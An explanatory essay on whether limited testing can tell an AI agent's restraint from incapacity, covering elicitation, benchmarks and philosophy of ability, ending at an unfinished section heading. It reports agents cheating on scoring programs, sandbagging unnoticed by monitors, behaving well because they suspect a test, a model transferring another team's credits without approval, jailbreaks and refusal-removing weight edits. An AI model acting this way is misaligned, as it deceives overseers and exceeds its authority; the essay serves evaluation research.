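# Can limited testing show that an AI system held back rather than lacked the ability?

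## Why a harmless outcome does not show restraint

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, tap buttons and move files as well as write text. People who test these agents for safety look for extreme strategies, which are actions that would serve the agent's task or goal but cross a limit, such as tampering with the program that scores its work or attacking a system outside its task. If an agent has the opportunity to use an extreme strategy and does not, the reason may be restraint, meaning that it could have carried the strategy out but its goals, values or training kept it from doing so. The reason may also be incapacity, meaning that it could not have carried the strategy out. The two look the same from outside, but incapacity can end when someone supplies a better model or tool.

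Agents that operate smartphones have the same problem on a small scale. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 risky moments from real phone use across more than 130 Chinese apps. At each moment they gave an agent the user's instruction, the recent actions and the current screen, asked for the next action, and sorted the answer into one of three categories. Suppose the user wants to download a song, and the screen now shows a page selling a subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to tap the subscribe button. The third category covers failures such as tapping somewhere irrelevant, leaving the page or producing a malformed command. These failures don't help the user, but they also spend no money, so a test that counts only harm scores them as highly as the safe action.

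The study covered eight agents. Here is how three of them did on the 684 cases that the scoring program could handle:

| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | No harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 92.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 75.4% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% |

AutoGLM 9B, a small model built for operating phones, took the safe action in only 19.0% of cases, a third of Claude Opus 4.6's rate, yet the two look about equally safe in the last column. In most of the cases where AutoGLM did no harm, it had failed to recognize what mattered on the screen. Kimi 2.5 did more harm than either model. It usually found the relevant part of the screen but too often pressed the wrong thing there.

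AutoGLM's record looks worse when broken down by type of case. In cases that call for refusing a harmful instruction, simply carrying on can count as unsafe, and AutoGLM took the unsafe action in 33.3% of them. On deceptive screens, where an agent must pick out the right button, it did nothing useful 100% of the time. AutoGLM was unsafe most often where harm took the least skill, as one would expect if lack of skill explained much of its harmlessness elsewhere.

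To test whether "nothing useful" reflects inability or is just a catch-all for odd answers, Tang and colleagues took the screenshots away from five agents on a subset of 200 cases. The average rate of doing nothing useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, and the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. Safe actions also fell, from about 52% to about 19%, so the drop in unsafe actions doesn't show better judgment. Across the eight agents, the rate of doing something relevant at a risky moment correlated closely with ordinary phone skill (0.906), while the share of relevant actions that were safe hardly correlated with it (0.239). Eight agents is a small sample, but the difference between the two correlations is large.

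Tang and colleagues do not treat "nothing useful" as proof of any deep inability either, and their data support that choice. Claude's rate of doing nothing useful is not a fixed property of the model, since it rose from 38.0% to 51.5% when they reran the agents with a prompt that set looser rules about asking permission. The rate for GPT-5.5, an extra model in this part of the study, fell from 37.7% to 34.5%.

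Even a safe action does not fully establish restraint. An agent that stops to ask the user might have been unable to find the subscribe button. The best evidence comes from 102 cases in which the safe and unsafe actions are both taps, at well-separated points on the same screen. An agent that hits the safe target has shown that it can read that screen and hit things on it, so it is hard to believe that it couldn't have hit the unsafe one. Claude took the safe tap in 54.9% of these cases and the unsafe one in 6.9%. AutoGLM never hit either target, so its record on those screens is no evidence of restraint.

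### Elicitation and the ceiling

The obvious next step is to help the weak agent and see what it does. Testers could give AutoGLM worked examples, a tool that labels the buttons, several attempts at each screen, or extra training on Chinese app menus. These are all forms of elicitation, which means any procedure meant to bring out what a model can do, whether through instructions, examples, tools, more computing time or further training. Elicitation effort, written *e*, is the resources used for this, including attempts, tokens, staff time, training runs and the number of different methods.

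After spending *e*, testers have a best performance so far. Call it the demonstrated level, C(*e*). What they would like to know is the ceiling, C\*, the best performance that any method in a stated class could bring out. The elicitation gap is the difference:

elicitation gap = C\* − C(*e*)

Testers can measure C(*e*), but they never directly observe C\* or the gap, so a demonstrated level is only a lower bound on C\*.

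The words "in a stated class" matter because, with no limit on method, the ceiling is whatever the best imaginable engineering could achieve starting from that model, which is not very informative. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance at a task, so no clear boundary marks where elicitation should stop. It therefore targets the abilities that would be accessible with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. A company worried about what its own agent might do on an internal network, with nobody tampering, would want a different class.

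Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw on the philosophy of human action to explain why we might suppose a model has a stable ability underlying its test scores. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". Their running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room he gets them wrong, but he still has the skill. A language model's performance can also vary with conditions while its competence stays the same, and those conditions include the prompt, the tools and the way the software picks each next word. The definition requires reliability because a lucky guess is not a skill. It refers to trying because testers can't learn whether an attempt would have worked from a model that never makes one.

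Restraint can be hard to distinguish from inability. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a person with a pathological aversion to small red candies, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a psychological block can take away an ability, in the ordinary sense of the word, just as a physical one can. If a model is trained so thoroughly against breaking into other systems that no ordinary request gets it to start, it is similarly unclear whether the model is holding back or lacks the ability.

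For safety purposes, a trained aversion is better classed as restraint than as incapacity, so long as the skill would appear once something got the model to try. Such aversions can be overcome. Harding and Sharadin point to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse, as a case where performance changes but the underlying ability does not. Evaluators who class a trained aversion as incapacity will be unprepared for a jailbreak that brings out the skill.

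### Other reasons for leaving an option alone

A harmless outcome can have a third explanation besides restraint or inability. The agent might be able to carry out an extreme strategy but leave it unused for reasons that have little to do with restraint.

An AI system may cause no harm because it didn't notice the option to. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether agents exploit flaws in how their work gets scored, an agent has to come across the flaw while exploring its files before it can use it. An agent that never opens the right file will therefore show no cheating. What agents write about their work is of limited help in telling whether they noticed. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and two automated judges agreed that the agent had cheated in 681 runs. In 404 of those runs (59.3%), the agent's writing identified the specific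 shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. In the rest, the agent took the shortcut without doing either. If agents can use a shortcut without mentioning it, their silence is poor evidence that they missed it.

An agent may also cause no harm because it had no reason to break the rules. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this by giving ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, and changing one condition at a time. With the shortcut forbidden and the official route open, the models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. With the official route blocked, so that only the shortcut would finish the job, they took it in 37 of 210. Where the rules allowed the shortcut, making it useless cut its use by 7.6 percentage points. Agents completed 98.9% of the valid runs in which the official route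 was open, so a good part of the good behaviour in the baseline reflects how little they had to gain from the shortcut.

The third possibility is that the agent believed it was being watched. An agent that behaves well for that reason has the ability to do otherwise and is, in a weak sense, holding back, but nobody should count on it to behave well when it thinks it is unobserved. In one blocked-route run, a Gemini model wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear remarks of this sort in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, but they do not know how often models were aware of being tested without saying so. A model that suspects a test might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging and can distort measurements of ability.

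GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each went through 168 runs of *Instrumental Choices* without taking any shortcut that the scoring program or its reviewers counted. A "record of restraint" here means the occasions when a strategy was open to an agent and the agent did not use it, whatever the reason. In some of these runs the shortcut had no use, and in most of the others the official route worked. The runs where the official route was blocked are stronger evidence that a model held back, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that those results also depend on whether the model is capable of getting around the block.

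One pair of runs comes close to showing restraint. In both, a team's cloud budget is 500 credits short and the approved remedies have run out. A transfer tool could move the credits from another team, but the rules forbid this without the finance department's approval. GLM-5.1 made the transfer and wrote that finance would reconcile it later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GPT-5.5 is unlikely to have lacked the ability, since the transfer only required running a supplied tool, which it had been doing throughout the task. It also had a clear incentive to make the transfer. The remaining explanations are that it showed restraint or that it suspected a test, and a single pair of runs chosen as an illustration can't establish which is correct.

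*PropensityBench* (2025) applies the same method more widely, giving the agent the dangerous tool so that the result depends on its choice and not on its skill. This is a sensible way to measure propensity, which is how likely a model is to do something in a given situation, as distinct from whether it can. It works for strategies that take one simple action. But when an extreme strategy takes forty difficult steps, handing over the finished tool means the test can't show whether the model could have carried them out. And when situations differ in difficulty, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) warns, a propensity score can easily measure ability by accident.

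### Four senses of "could"

Restraint requires that the agent could have done otherwise. People who argue about whether an agent held back often mean different things by "could have", because they have different conditions in mind. At least four of these meanings matter.

1. **Unaided, in the situation.** The agent would have found the strategy and carried it out with the instructions, tools and time it actually had.
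2. **When told to.** It would have succeeded if somebody had pointed at the strategy and asked for it.
3. **With better tools or more computing time.** The same model would have succeeded inside better software, or with more attempts or longer to think.
4. **After further training.** A retrained version of the model would have succeeded.

*SchemeArena* (2026), a test of covert misbehaviour by agents, treats the first two separately, examining when agents scheme voluntarily and what makes them succeed at scheming once they have guidance. An agent can succeed with guidance but never scheme voluntarily, because the idea would not occur to it. The reverse also happens. A model may refuse a direct order to attack a server but end up attacking it while pursuing some other goal, so the list is not strictly ordered.

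A harmless outcome may also reflect a lack of tools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a trained tennis player with no racquet or court nearby. She has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to do it then. A model that can only write text is in the same position with most extreme strategies, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model that is "safe" with text alone may become unsafe once it has tools. The software around the model, called the scaffold, also takes work to get right. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers got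 the model to do it.

Further training is the hardest of the four to interpret, because it can create an ability as well as bring out an existing one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making already accessible behaviour more likely from expanding the set of behaviours that the model can reach. If a model is trained to pick locks and then succeeds, its success does little to show that it was holding back before the training.

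The relevant sense of "could" depends on who is asking. Someone who wants to know whether an agent held back from attacking a neighbouring server on a particular occasion needs the first sense. A developer about to publish a model's weights, which strangers could then retrain, needs the fourth. Anyone who claims that an agent showed restraint has to say which sense they mean, because confusing them leads to errors. For instance, a company might praise its agent's restraint based on an ability that appeared only after a month of extra training, or deny that the agent has the ability because it failed with no tools and one attempt.

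The choice of sense also determines which class of methods defines the ceiling. Testers then make a finite effort *e* to get the agent to carry out the extreme strategy. What can they conclude about incapacity if the elicitation succeeds, and what can they conclude if it fails?

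## The argument that claims of restraint cannot be tested

A sceptic will answer that if elicitation fails, testers have learned nothing about whether the agent held back from using the strategy or was unable to use it. Praise for its restraint would then be unfounded until someone had got it to use that strategy.

Let S be an extreme strategy, such as breaking into a neighbouring server, and let *s* be the level of performance needed to carry out S.

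1. Anyone who claims that an agent showed restraint about S claims, among other things, that it could have carried S out.
2. "It could have carried S out" means that some method of elicitation would bring its performance up to *s*. In symbols, C\* ≥ *s*.
3. Testers spend a finite effort *e* and observe C(*e*). They never observe C\*, and C(*e*) never exceeds it.
4. If C(*e*) reaches *s*, then C\* does too, and the agent could have carried S out.
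5. If C(*e*) falls short of *s*, C\* may still lie on either side of *s*. Everything the testers saw fits both possibilities.
6. Further effort doesn't change this, because there is always another method that nobody has tried.
7. No run of failures, however long, can therefore refute the claim that the agent could have carried S out.
8. Nobody can test a claim that no observation could refute. So until somebody elicits S, nobody can test the claim that the agent showed restraint about it.

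The first five steps follow from the definitions. If the argument goes wrong, it goes wrong in the last three.

### Why successes and failures count differently

"The model can do S" is what philosophers call an existential statement, because it asserts that at least one method works. "The model cannot do S" is a universal statement, because it asserts that every method fails. A single success proves that the model can do S, but a finite number of failures doesn't prove that it cannot, since the next method might work.

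The philosopher of science Karl Popper built his account of science on this difference. He proposed that a scientific claim is one that observations could refute. An older view held that it is one that somebody could verify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains his objection that the older view lets in "unicorns exist", which nobody can show to be false because a unicorn missing from one place might turn up in another. The older view also shuts out "all swans are white", because nobody can check every swan.

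One of Popper's examples closely resembles the problem of elicitation. It is the claim that some finite sequence of Latin couplets, pronounced in the right manner at the right time and place, makes the Devil appear. Nobody can refute this by reciting couplets, because there are always more couplets and other ways to say them. The claim "the model can do S" has the same form, with prompts in place of couplets and a break-in in place of the Devil. Popper thought the claim about the Devil was false, but he held that the grounds for rejecting it could not be observations.

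The universal statement does better by Popper's standard. He compared laws of nature to prohibitions, and restated the conservation of energy as "there is no perpetual motion machine". "No method gets this model to break into the server" has the same form, and one success would refute it. Popper would therefore count incapacity as a scientific explanation for a harmless outcome, but not restraint, because restraint rests on an existential claim.

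### Three versions of the argument

People can use this logic to support conclusions of quite different strength.

The mildest version of the argument is that a failed attempt to elicit a capability doesn't show whether the system held back or lacked the ability. Suppose testers ask an agent to break into a replica of the server, give it hacking tools and fifty attempts, and watch it fail every time. The agent may lack the skill, but it's also possible that the prompts were poor, the tools were wrong for the job, or the model was sandbagging.

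In another version of the argument, the sceptic claims that whatever testers get an agent to do, there will always be a more extreme strategy that it avoids only because it is incapable of it. Say an agent has left its scoring script alone in a thousand runs, and testers have shown that it can edit the script when told to. That looks like restraint. But the agent has also never attacked the machine that stores the scores, and nobody knows whether it could. If testers get it to do that too, they still won't know whether it could hide such an attack from a company's security staff for a month.

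The ladder claim is hard to verify and hard to refute. To verify it, testers would have to show that every method of reaching some strategy fails. To refute it, they would need successes on every rung. Statements that nest an existential claim inside a universal one often have this problem. Banno (2020), in *Confirmable and influential metaphysics*, a forum discussion of the philosopher John Watkins, gives the example "every event has a cause". Nobody can examine every event, and an event with no known cause may have an undiscovered one.

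The harshest version of the argument concerns tests that nobody should run. Testers will not let an agent attack a working hospital's network to find out whether it can. If an agent edited the scoring script, testers would at least know that it was able to. But a successful attack on the hospital would be a catastrophe, so the sceptic can say that testers can neither verify nor refute a claim of restraint.

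### Who holds the premises

Most people who defend these premises are writing about dangerous abilities or scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend), not about restraint.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this argument most firmly. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they argue that tests can establish lower bounds on what a system can do but not upper bounds. They see "no principled methods to tell whether capabilities are being optimally elicited", and they think more thorough testing would not solve this as long as testers measure ability by watching behaviour.

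The argument's main example is a security test called CyberSecEval 2. At first, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the test's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. Then a project called Naptime ran the same model inside better software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Someone who had seen only the first result, and then watched the model leave a vulnerable program alone, would naturally have assumed it lacked the ability to exploit the program, and would have greatly underestimated the model.

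Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model able to do only some steps of a dangerous task might pick up the missing ones from material it reads while working. A tester who adds up the scores for the individual steps can't tell whether this will happen.

They also find the same asymmetry in tests of how a model chooses to behave. A honeypot is a staged situation in which a system could do harm, apparently without being detected. Testers learn something if the system does the harm, but if it behaves well, they have no robust evidence that it is safe, since it may have recognized the test. Honeypot results are closer to the question of restraint than hacking scores are, because a claim of restraint is partly about the system's reasons, and a finite number of well-behaved runs cannot prove those either.

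The sceptic's argument goes further than Barnett and Thiergart's paper. They write that a failed elicitation does not "on its own" provide "strong evidence" of inability, so it could still be weak evidence, or part of a stronger case when combined with other evidence. They also make an exception for misuse. If the worry is that criminals will get a model to do something, testers need only try as hard as the criminals could. Testers might manage that if they alone can retrain the model or use a copy without safety training, though Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current testing is good enough.

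Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion, but word it more mildly, in the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities drawn up around a conference of more than 100 participants. They write that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". The words "not yet" limit the claim to the current state of testing and don't suggest that the problem is insoluble. They also ask for better methods of finding rare or suppressed abilities.

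Their example is a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. This is a different kind of miss from the 5% on CyberSecEval. A model that can give bomb instructions in response to Morse code presumably had the knowledge all along, and the testers overlooked a way around its refusals. So the case is better evidence that restraint can be incomplete than that testers cannot tell restraint from inability.

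Applying this argument to restraint extends it to the opposite mistake. People who fear a dangerous model worry that testers will conclude it lacks an ability it has, while people who doubt a claim of restraint worry that admirers will credit the model with an ability it lacks. The same gap in the evidence allows both mistakes, but a reader can accept the warning about upper bounds without accepting that claims of restraint are untestable.

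### What happened with the apes

Scientists have faced a similar question before. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, argue that researchers find AI scheming too readily. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. That history is just as useful for thinking about restraint.

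A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Koko, a gorilla, learned more than 1,000 signs, and her trainer announced that language was no longer exclusive to humans. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the field assumed that an ape's language ability would be instantly recognizable if the conditions for eliciting it were right. Anyone who holds that assumption can blame every failed session on the conditions rather than the ape. The claim that some ape, taught in some way, could learn a language is an existential statement, so no number of failed sessions could have refuted it.

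Yet the research programme did collapse, losing its funding after the psychologist Herb Terrace published his findings on a chimp named Nim Chimpsky. Terrace, who had hoped to succeed with Nim, documented every interaction between Nim and his trainers and counted the signs. The trainers had been cueing the right signs without knowing it. Nim's longest celebrated "sentence" had 16 signs, nearly all of them repeated requests for an orange. Terrace also proposed a more mundane explanation, that the chimps had learned to sign rapidly until they got a treat, and the recordings fitted it.

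Terrace tested a narrower claim than the unlimited one about apes, namely that these recorded signs had the structure of a language, against a rival explanation with a different prediction. His test changed informed opinion even though it did not refute the unlimited claim. This counts against the sceptic's inference that a claim nobody can refute is also one nobody can test.

The comparison is also a reason for some caution about praising agents. In one of the studies that Summerfield and colleagues criticize, researchers told a model to write favourable comments about a fictional carmaker, then asked it to report any unethical requests to an auditor. The model did not mention the comments, and the researchers called this spontaneous deception. But the model may not have regarded the request as unethical. The critics object that the researchers confused committing an act with omitting one.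 A record of restraint consists entirely of omissions, so the objection applies even more strongly to it. The critics recommend testing ability and propensity separately.

They concede that the analogy fails in one respect, because AI abilities grow fast and those of apes do not. GPT-4 Turbo's 5% score became obsolete once the model was given better software, Naptime, but no such upgrade could have overturned Nim's negative result.

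### From "cannot be refuted" to "cannot be tested"

Step 8 depends on the assumption that a claim nobody can refute is also one nobody can test. Popper did use "testable" to mean "refutable", but he also noted that an existential statement can be verified, by finding the thing, even when it cannot be refuted. An attempt to elicit S is a test in the ordinary sense, because success would establish that the agent could do it. It is also a test in Popper's sense, though of the rival explanation, incapacity, which success would refute. If that explanation survives weak attempts, that means little, but Popper thought a theory earned some standing by surviving severe ones. How much the failures should lower confidence that the agent can do S is a question of probability, which the logic of "some" and "every" does not settle.

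Step 8 is also faulty because restraint requires more than ability, and testers can find that another requirement is unmet even if they don't know C\*. An agent did not hold back from using a shortcut if its logs show that it never came across it. An agent that behaves well only until the official route is blocked, as some did in the office tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, was not restrained by its values.

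The argument depends mostly on step 6. "There is always another method" is true only because the argument never specifies which methods count. Popper classed "there exists a sea-serpent" as untestable, but not "there is a sea-serpent now on view in the British Museum", which anyone can check by visiting. Claims about models can also be made testable by making them more specific. Suppose a company claims that its agent could have broken into a particular test server. It predicts in advance that an outside team of three will get the agent in within two weeks, using a listed set of hacking tools, direct instructions and up to 200 attempts. If the team runs the trial and the agent never gets in, the claim is false.

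| Claim | After one success | After failures |
|---|---|---|
| Some method gets the model to do S | Verified | Open, however many there are |
| No method gets the model to do S | Refuted | Open, however many there are |
| This team, with these methods and this budget, will get the model to do S | Verified | Refuted once the budget runs out |

The claim in the last row must describe a specific procedure, not just a type of method. "Direct instructions" covers countless wordings, so a claim that *some* instruction would work is as open-ended as the one about couplets. A prediction about what a given team will achieve in two weeks can be checked when the two weeks are over.

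If a team tries to elicit an ability and fails, someone who believes the system is holding back can still say that the team was incompetent or had an off week. Popper granted that people can rescue any theory by doubting the experimenter or adding a convenient assumption, and his answer was to decide beforehand not to do it. For elicitation, that means agreeing on the team and the pass mark before anyone sees a result. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) similarly proposes that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate, and defend them before outside experts.

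The agent might still be able to do S by some method outside the list, so a sceptic may reply that naming the methods changes the subject. But a developer gives up nothing of value by naming them, because a claim of restraint is worth little if it rests on a ceiling that allows any method. By that standard, even a weak chatbot would count as showing restraint whenever it didn't attack a bank.

### What is left of each version

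The ambiguity version's conclusion no longer holds once someone names the strategy, the methods and the budget, because failure then refutes a definite claim. Its warning still applies, because failure does not show that the model lacked the skill. A model that sandbagged through the two weeks would produce the same result as an unskilled one. Further training may overcome such resistance, but Barnett and Thiergart note that trainers need examples of the skill to train on, and they have none for a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

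Testers face a similar problem with an agent acting by itself. They can list the tools and time it had but not the ideas it might have had, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify assuming that testers have drawn out everything an autonomous system could do. The ambiguity between restraint and inability is therefore serious for capable models that may be resisting their testers or outthinking them, but much less serious for a model like AutoGLM 9B, whose failures came on ordinary phone screens.

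The ladder version is the weakest. Suppose an agent has been shown to be able to edit its scoring script, but leaves it alone when editing would benefit it. The possibility that the agent couldn't hide from security staff for a month doesn't weaken the case that it showed restraint about the script. The sceptic also can't claim that a higher strategy on the ladder is out of reach, because that is a claim about all possible methods, and by steps 5 and 6 no finite search can establish it. The sceptic can say only that nobody has shown the higher strategy to be within reach, and that is only a reason to keep testing.

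The ladder argument also assumes that more extreme strategies are harder, but many are not. Moving another team's cloud credits without permission took GLM-5.1 a single call to a tool it already had. Deleting a company's only backup might take one command. A tester can quickly find out whether an agent is able to carry out strategies like these, however grave the act would be. The ladder argument does succeed against the claim that an agent would hold back from *every* extreme strategy, and developers should avoid making that claim.

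The version about forbidden trials is the strongest, because specifying the hospital, the tools and the budget doesn't make it acceptable to run the trial. Testers have to use a proxy, a safer task that stands in for the real one. Barnett and Thiergart explain that for someone trying to show a model is harmless, success at the proxy must be *necessary* for success at the real task, so that a model that fails the proxy would fail the real task too. For someone claiming restraint, success at the proxy must instead be *sufficient*, so that a model that passes could also have done the real task.

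A replica network with its alarms switched off is a good proxy for ruling out danger, because a model that can't break into it is unlikely to break into a guarded network. But it is a poor proxy for crediting restraint, because breaking into it is only weak evidence that the model could break into a network where somebody is watching. To support a claim of restraint, testers need a replica at least as hard as the original. They can probably build one for a break-in, since software is easy to copy and they can add defenders. They can't build one for a strategy that depends on deceiving thousands of real people over several months, because no one can copy the people. For such strategies, the sceptic's conclusion largely holds.

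## What one successful elicitation proves

Limited testing can rule out incapacity when elicitation succeeds, because a single success shows that the system has the ability. If an agent breaks into a replica server when asked, and later leaves an equally vulnerable server alone even though breaking in would help with its task, lack of skill is no longer a good explanation.

Success is also harder to fake than failure, because a model can deliberately perform below its ability but not above it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing, at least when testers told it to. However many times Astra failed a task, testers could still suspect that it was failing on purpose.

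But a model can pass a test by cheating. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. An agent that copies the answer from the scoring program shows that it can carry out a different extreme strategy. That is worth knowing, but testers who look only at the score will mistake it for hacking ability.

Sometimes the test is easier than its designers intended. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra took over the network in all 11 completed runs, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. But a mistake in the network's router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's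 hardened cyber range* (2026) explains, and no human defenders were on duty. Astra's 11 successes prove that it can take over that network from that starting point, but not that it could have got in from outside.

A single success can also be due to luck. Suppose an agent breaks into a server once in 200 independent attempts. If it later has one opportunity to break in and does no harm, restraint isn't needed to explain that, because it would have failed 199 times out of 200 anyway. But if a company runs the same agent 1,000 times and it tries every time, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3%. One success is therefore enough to show that the danger is real, but the agent needs a decent success rate before we can credit it with holding back on a particular occasion.

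### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Harding and Sharadin say that a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Philosophers call this kind of definition a conditional analysis, because it explains an ability by what would happen under a condition. Under this definition, elicitation has a clear purpose, which is to get the model to try and then see how often it succeeds.

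A plain instruction does little except get the model to try, but training may also teach it the skill. So testers can use the conditional analysis to support a claim of restraint only if their method of getting the model to try leaves its skill roughly unchanged.

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this. They asked three sizes of the same coding model to add a particular security flaw to safe programs. Then they edited each model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse, without retraining it or showing it worked examples, and asked again.

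| Model size | Refused before the edit | Succeeded after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 100% | 88–97% |
| 7 billion parameters | 73% on one set of programs, 5% on the other | 89–90% |
| 3 billion parameters | Almost never | 25–48% |

Before the edit, the largest model's behaviour didn't show whether it knew how to add the flaw. Afterwards it usually succeeded, and since the edit didn't teach it to write bad code, it must already have had the ability. The smallest model almost never refused even before the edit, yet it still failed more than half the time, so it lacked the skill.

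An edit like this might damage a model, which would make a low score hard to interpret. Carleo and colleagues therefore accepted an edited model only if it handled harmless prompts much as the original did. They named the flaw in their request and told the model roughly what to change, so the results measure what the models can do when told to, not what they would have thought of unaided.

Removing refusals won't bring out every ability. Testers often have to train a model on examples of the task, which again risks teaching it the skill. Suppose a model breaks into 2 of 100 test servers before training and 80 of 100 afterwards. Testers can use three controls to find out whether the training revealed an ability or taught one.

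Testers can keep the number of demonstrations small. Twenty short examples can teach little of a skill that takes people years to learn, though they may be enough to show the model that the testers want it to use that skill. Twenty thousand examples could teach the model the skill itself.

Testers can also train and test the model on different tasks. If the 100 test servers include servers from the training examples, the model may have memorized 80 solutions. If the test servers have different weaknesses from the training servers, memorization can't explain the result.

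The most informative control is to give the same training and test to a model that testers know lacks the skill. If its score also rises from 2 servers to 75, the training alone can produce nearly the whole gain, and the original result shows little about what the first model could do beforehand. If its score rises only to 10, the training seems to add about 8 servers, and most of the first model's gain of 78 probably came from ability it already had.

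The comparison is fair only if both models learn equally fast. A small, weak model might reach only 10 because it is slow to learn anything, and the first model's gain would then look like hidden ability when it was really quick learning. The ideal comparison would be an otherwise identical model trained on the same data with everything about hacking removed, but that is expensive. Researchers can also plant an ability in a model and then hide it, so they know in advance that the ability is there.

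These controls don't sharply separate eliciting an ability from teaching it. A model that needs five examples is closer to already having the ability than one that needs five thousand, but it is not obvious how many examples count as teaching. Anyone who claims that a model held back on a test still has to choose a cutoff, because an ability the model acquired after the test is irrelevant to that claim.

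### Lowering the difficulty

Testers can instead leave the agent's performance where it is and lower *s*, the level the strategy requires. If the strategy takes no more skill than choosing an item from a menu, the agent's choice is easier to interpret.

*PropensityBench* does this on a large scale, with 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying or deploying itself without permission). Each scenario is combined with six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of money, which makes 5,874 tasks. In every task the agent has two tools that would achieve the same result, one safe and one harmful. The instructions warn against the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. When the agent calls the safe tool correctly, it gets an error message that attributes the failure to the system behind the tool. The agent can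 then keep retrying, give up, or use the harmful tool, which is only simulated.

In *PropensityBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool 79.0% of the time under pressure. *PropensityBench* considers the models it tested unable to carry out such actions unaided, but testers can use this result to refute a claim of restraint without knowing whether the model has the ability. A model that chooses the harmful tool that often is not being held back by its values in that situation. The models in the study all date from 2025, so the figure is no guide to current models.

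The method also helps somewhat with strategies too dangerous to try. Testers must not let an agent attack a working hospital, but they can offer it a fake tool labelled as one that would do so.

A model that declines the tool has shown less than one that uses it, because it has only refused a single action with a warning attached. If it had the skill to carry out the strategy itself, the same decision would be spread over dozens of steps, many of them innocent on their own, and nobody would have labelled the dangerous ones. One of the study's experiments suggests that labels matter a great deal. OpenAI's o4-mini misbehaved in 15.8% of cases when the tool's name made the harm obvious. The rate rose to 59.3% when the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name, even though its function and warnings stayed the same. Calling the tool was equally easy both times, so the difference can't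 come from skill, and much of what looked like restraint was a reaction to the name.

### Counting attempts and completions

When a strategy is hard and testers can't reduce it to one tool call, they can still separate willingness from skill by running the agent in the same environment under two conditions, one where the rules forbid the strategy and one where the testers ask for it. In both they count how often the agent attempts the strategy and how often it completes it. The counts are related by simple arithmetic:

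completion rate = attempt rate × success rate per attempt

Here are invented results for two agents, with 200 runs in each condition:

| | Forbidden: attempts | Forbidden: completions | Requested: attempts | Requested: completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 | 3 | 190 | 152 |
| Agent B | 60 | 3 | 190 | 10 |

Each agent completed three attacks when the rules forbade them, so testers who counted only those would find the agents equally safe. Testers can distinguish the agents by also looking at the runs where they requested the attack. Agent A succeeds in 80% of its attempts when asked and hardly ever tries when forbidden, which is good evidence that something other than lack of ability holds it back. Agent B attempts the forbidden attack in 30% of runs and usually fails. If an upgrade gave B the same success rate as A, its 60 forbidden attempts would produce 48 completed attacks.

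Even that may be too low, because attempt rates depend partly on skill. An agent can't attempt something it hasn't noticed, and a weak agent may not try because it correctly predicts that it would fail. B might try more often if it were more likely to succeed.

The method fails if the agent refuses the request, because an agent that makes no attempts in the requested condition has no success rate there. Testers then still cannot tell whether the agent held back or lacked the ability, unless they can remove the refusals, as Carleo and colleagues did. Testers should also decide beforehand what counts as an attempt, because an agent that looks over a neighbouring server and then leaves might be planning an attack or might be lost.

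### Sabotage that models continue but don't start

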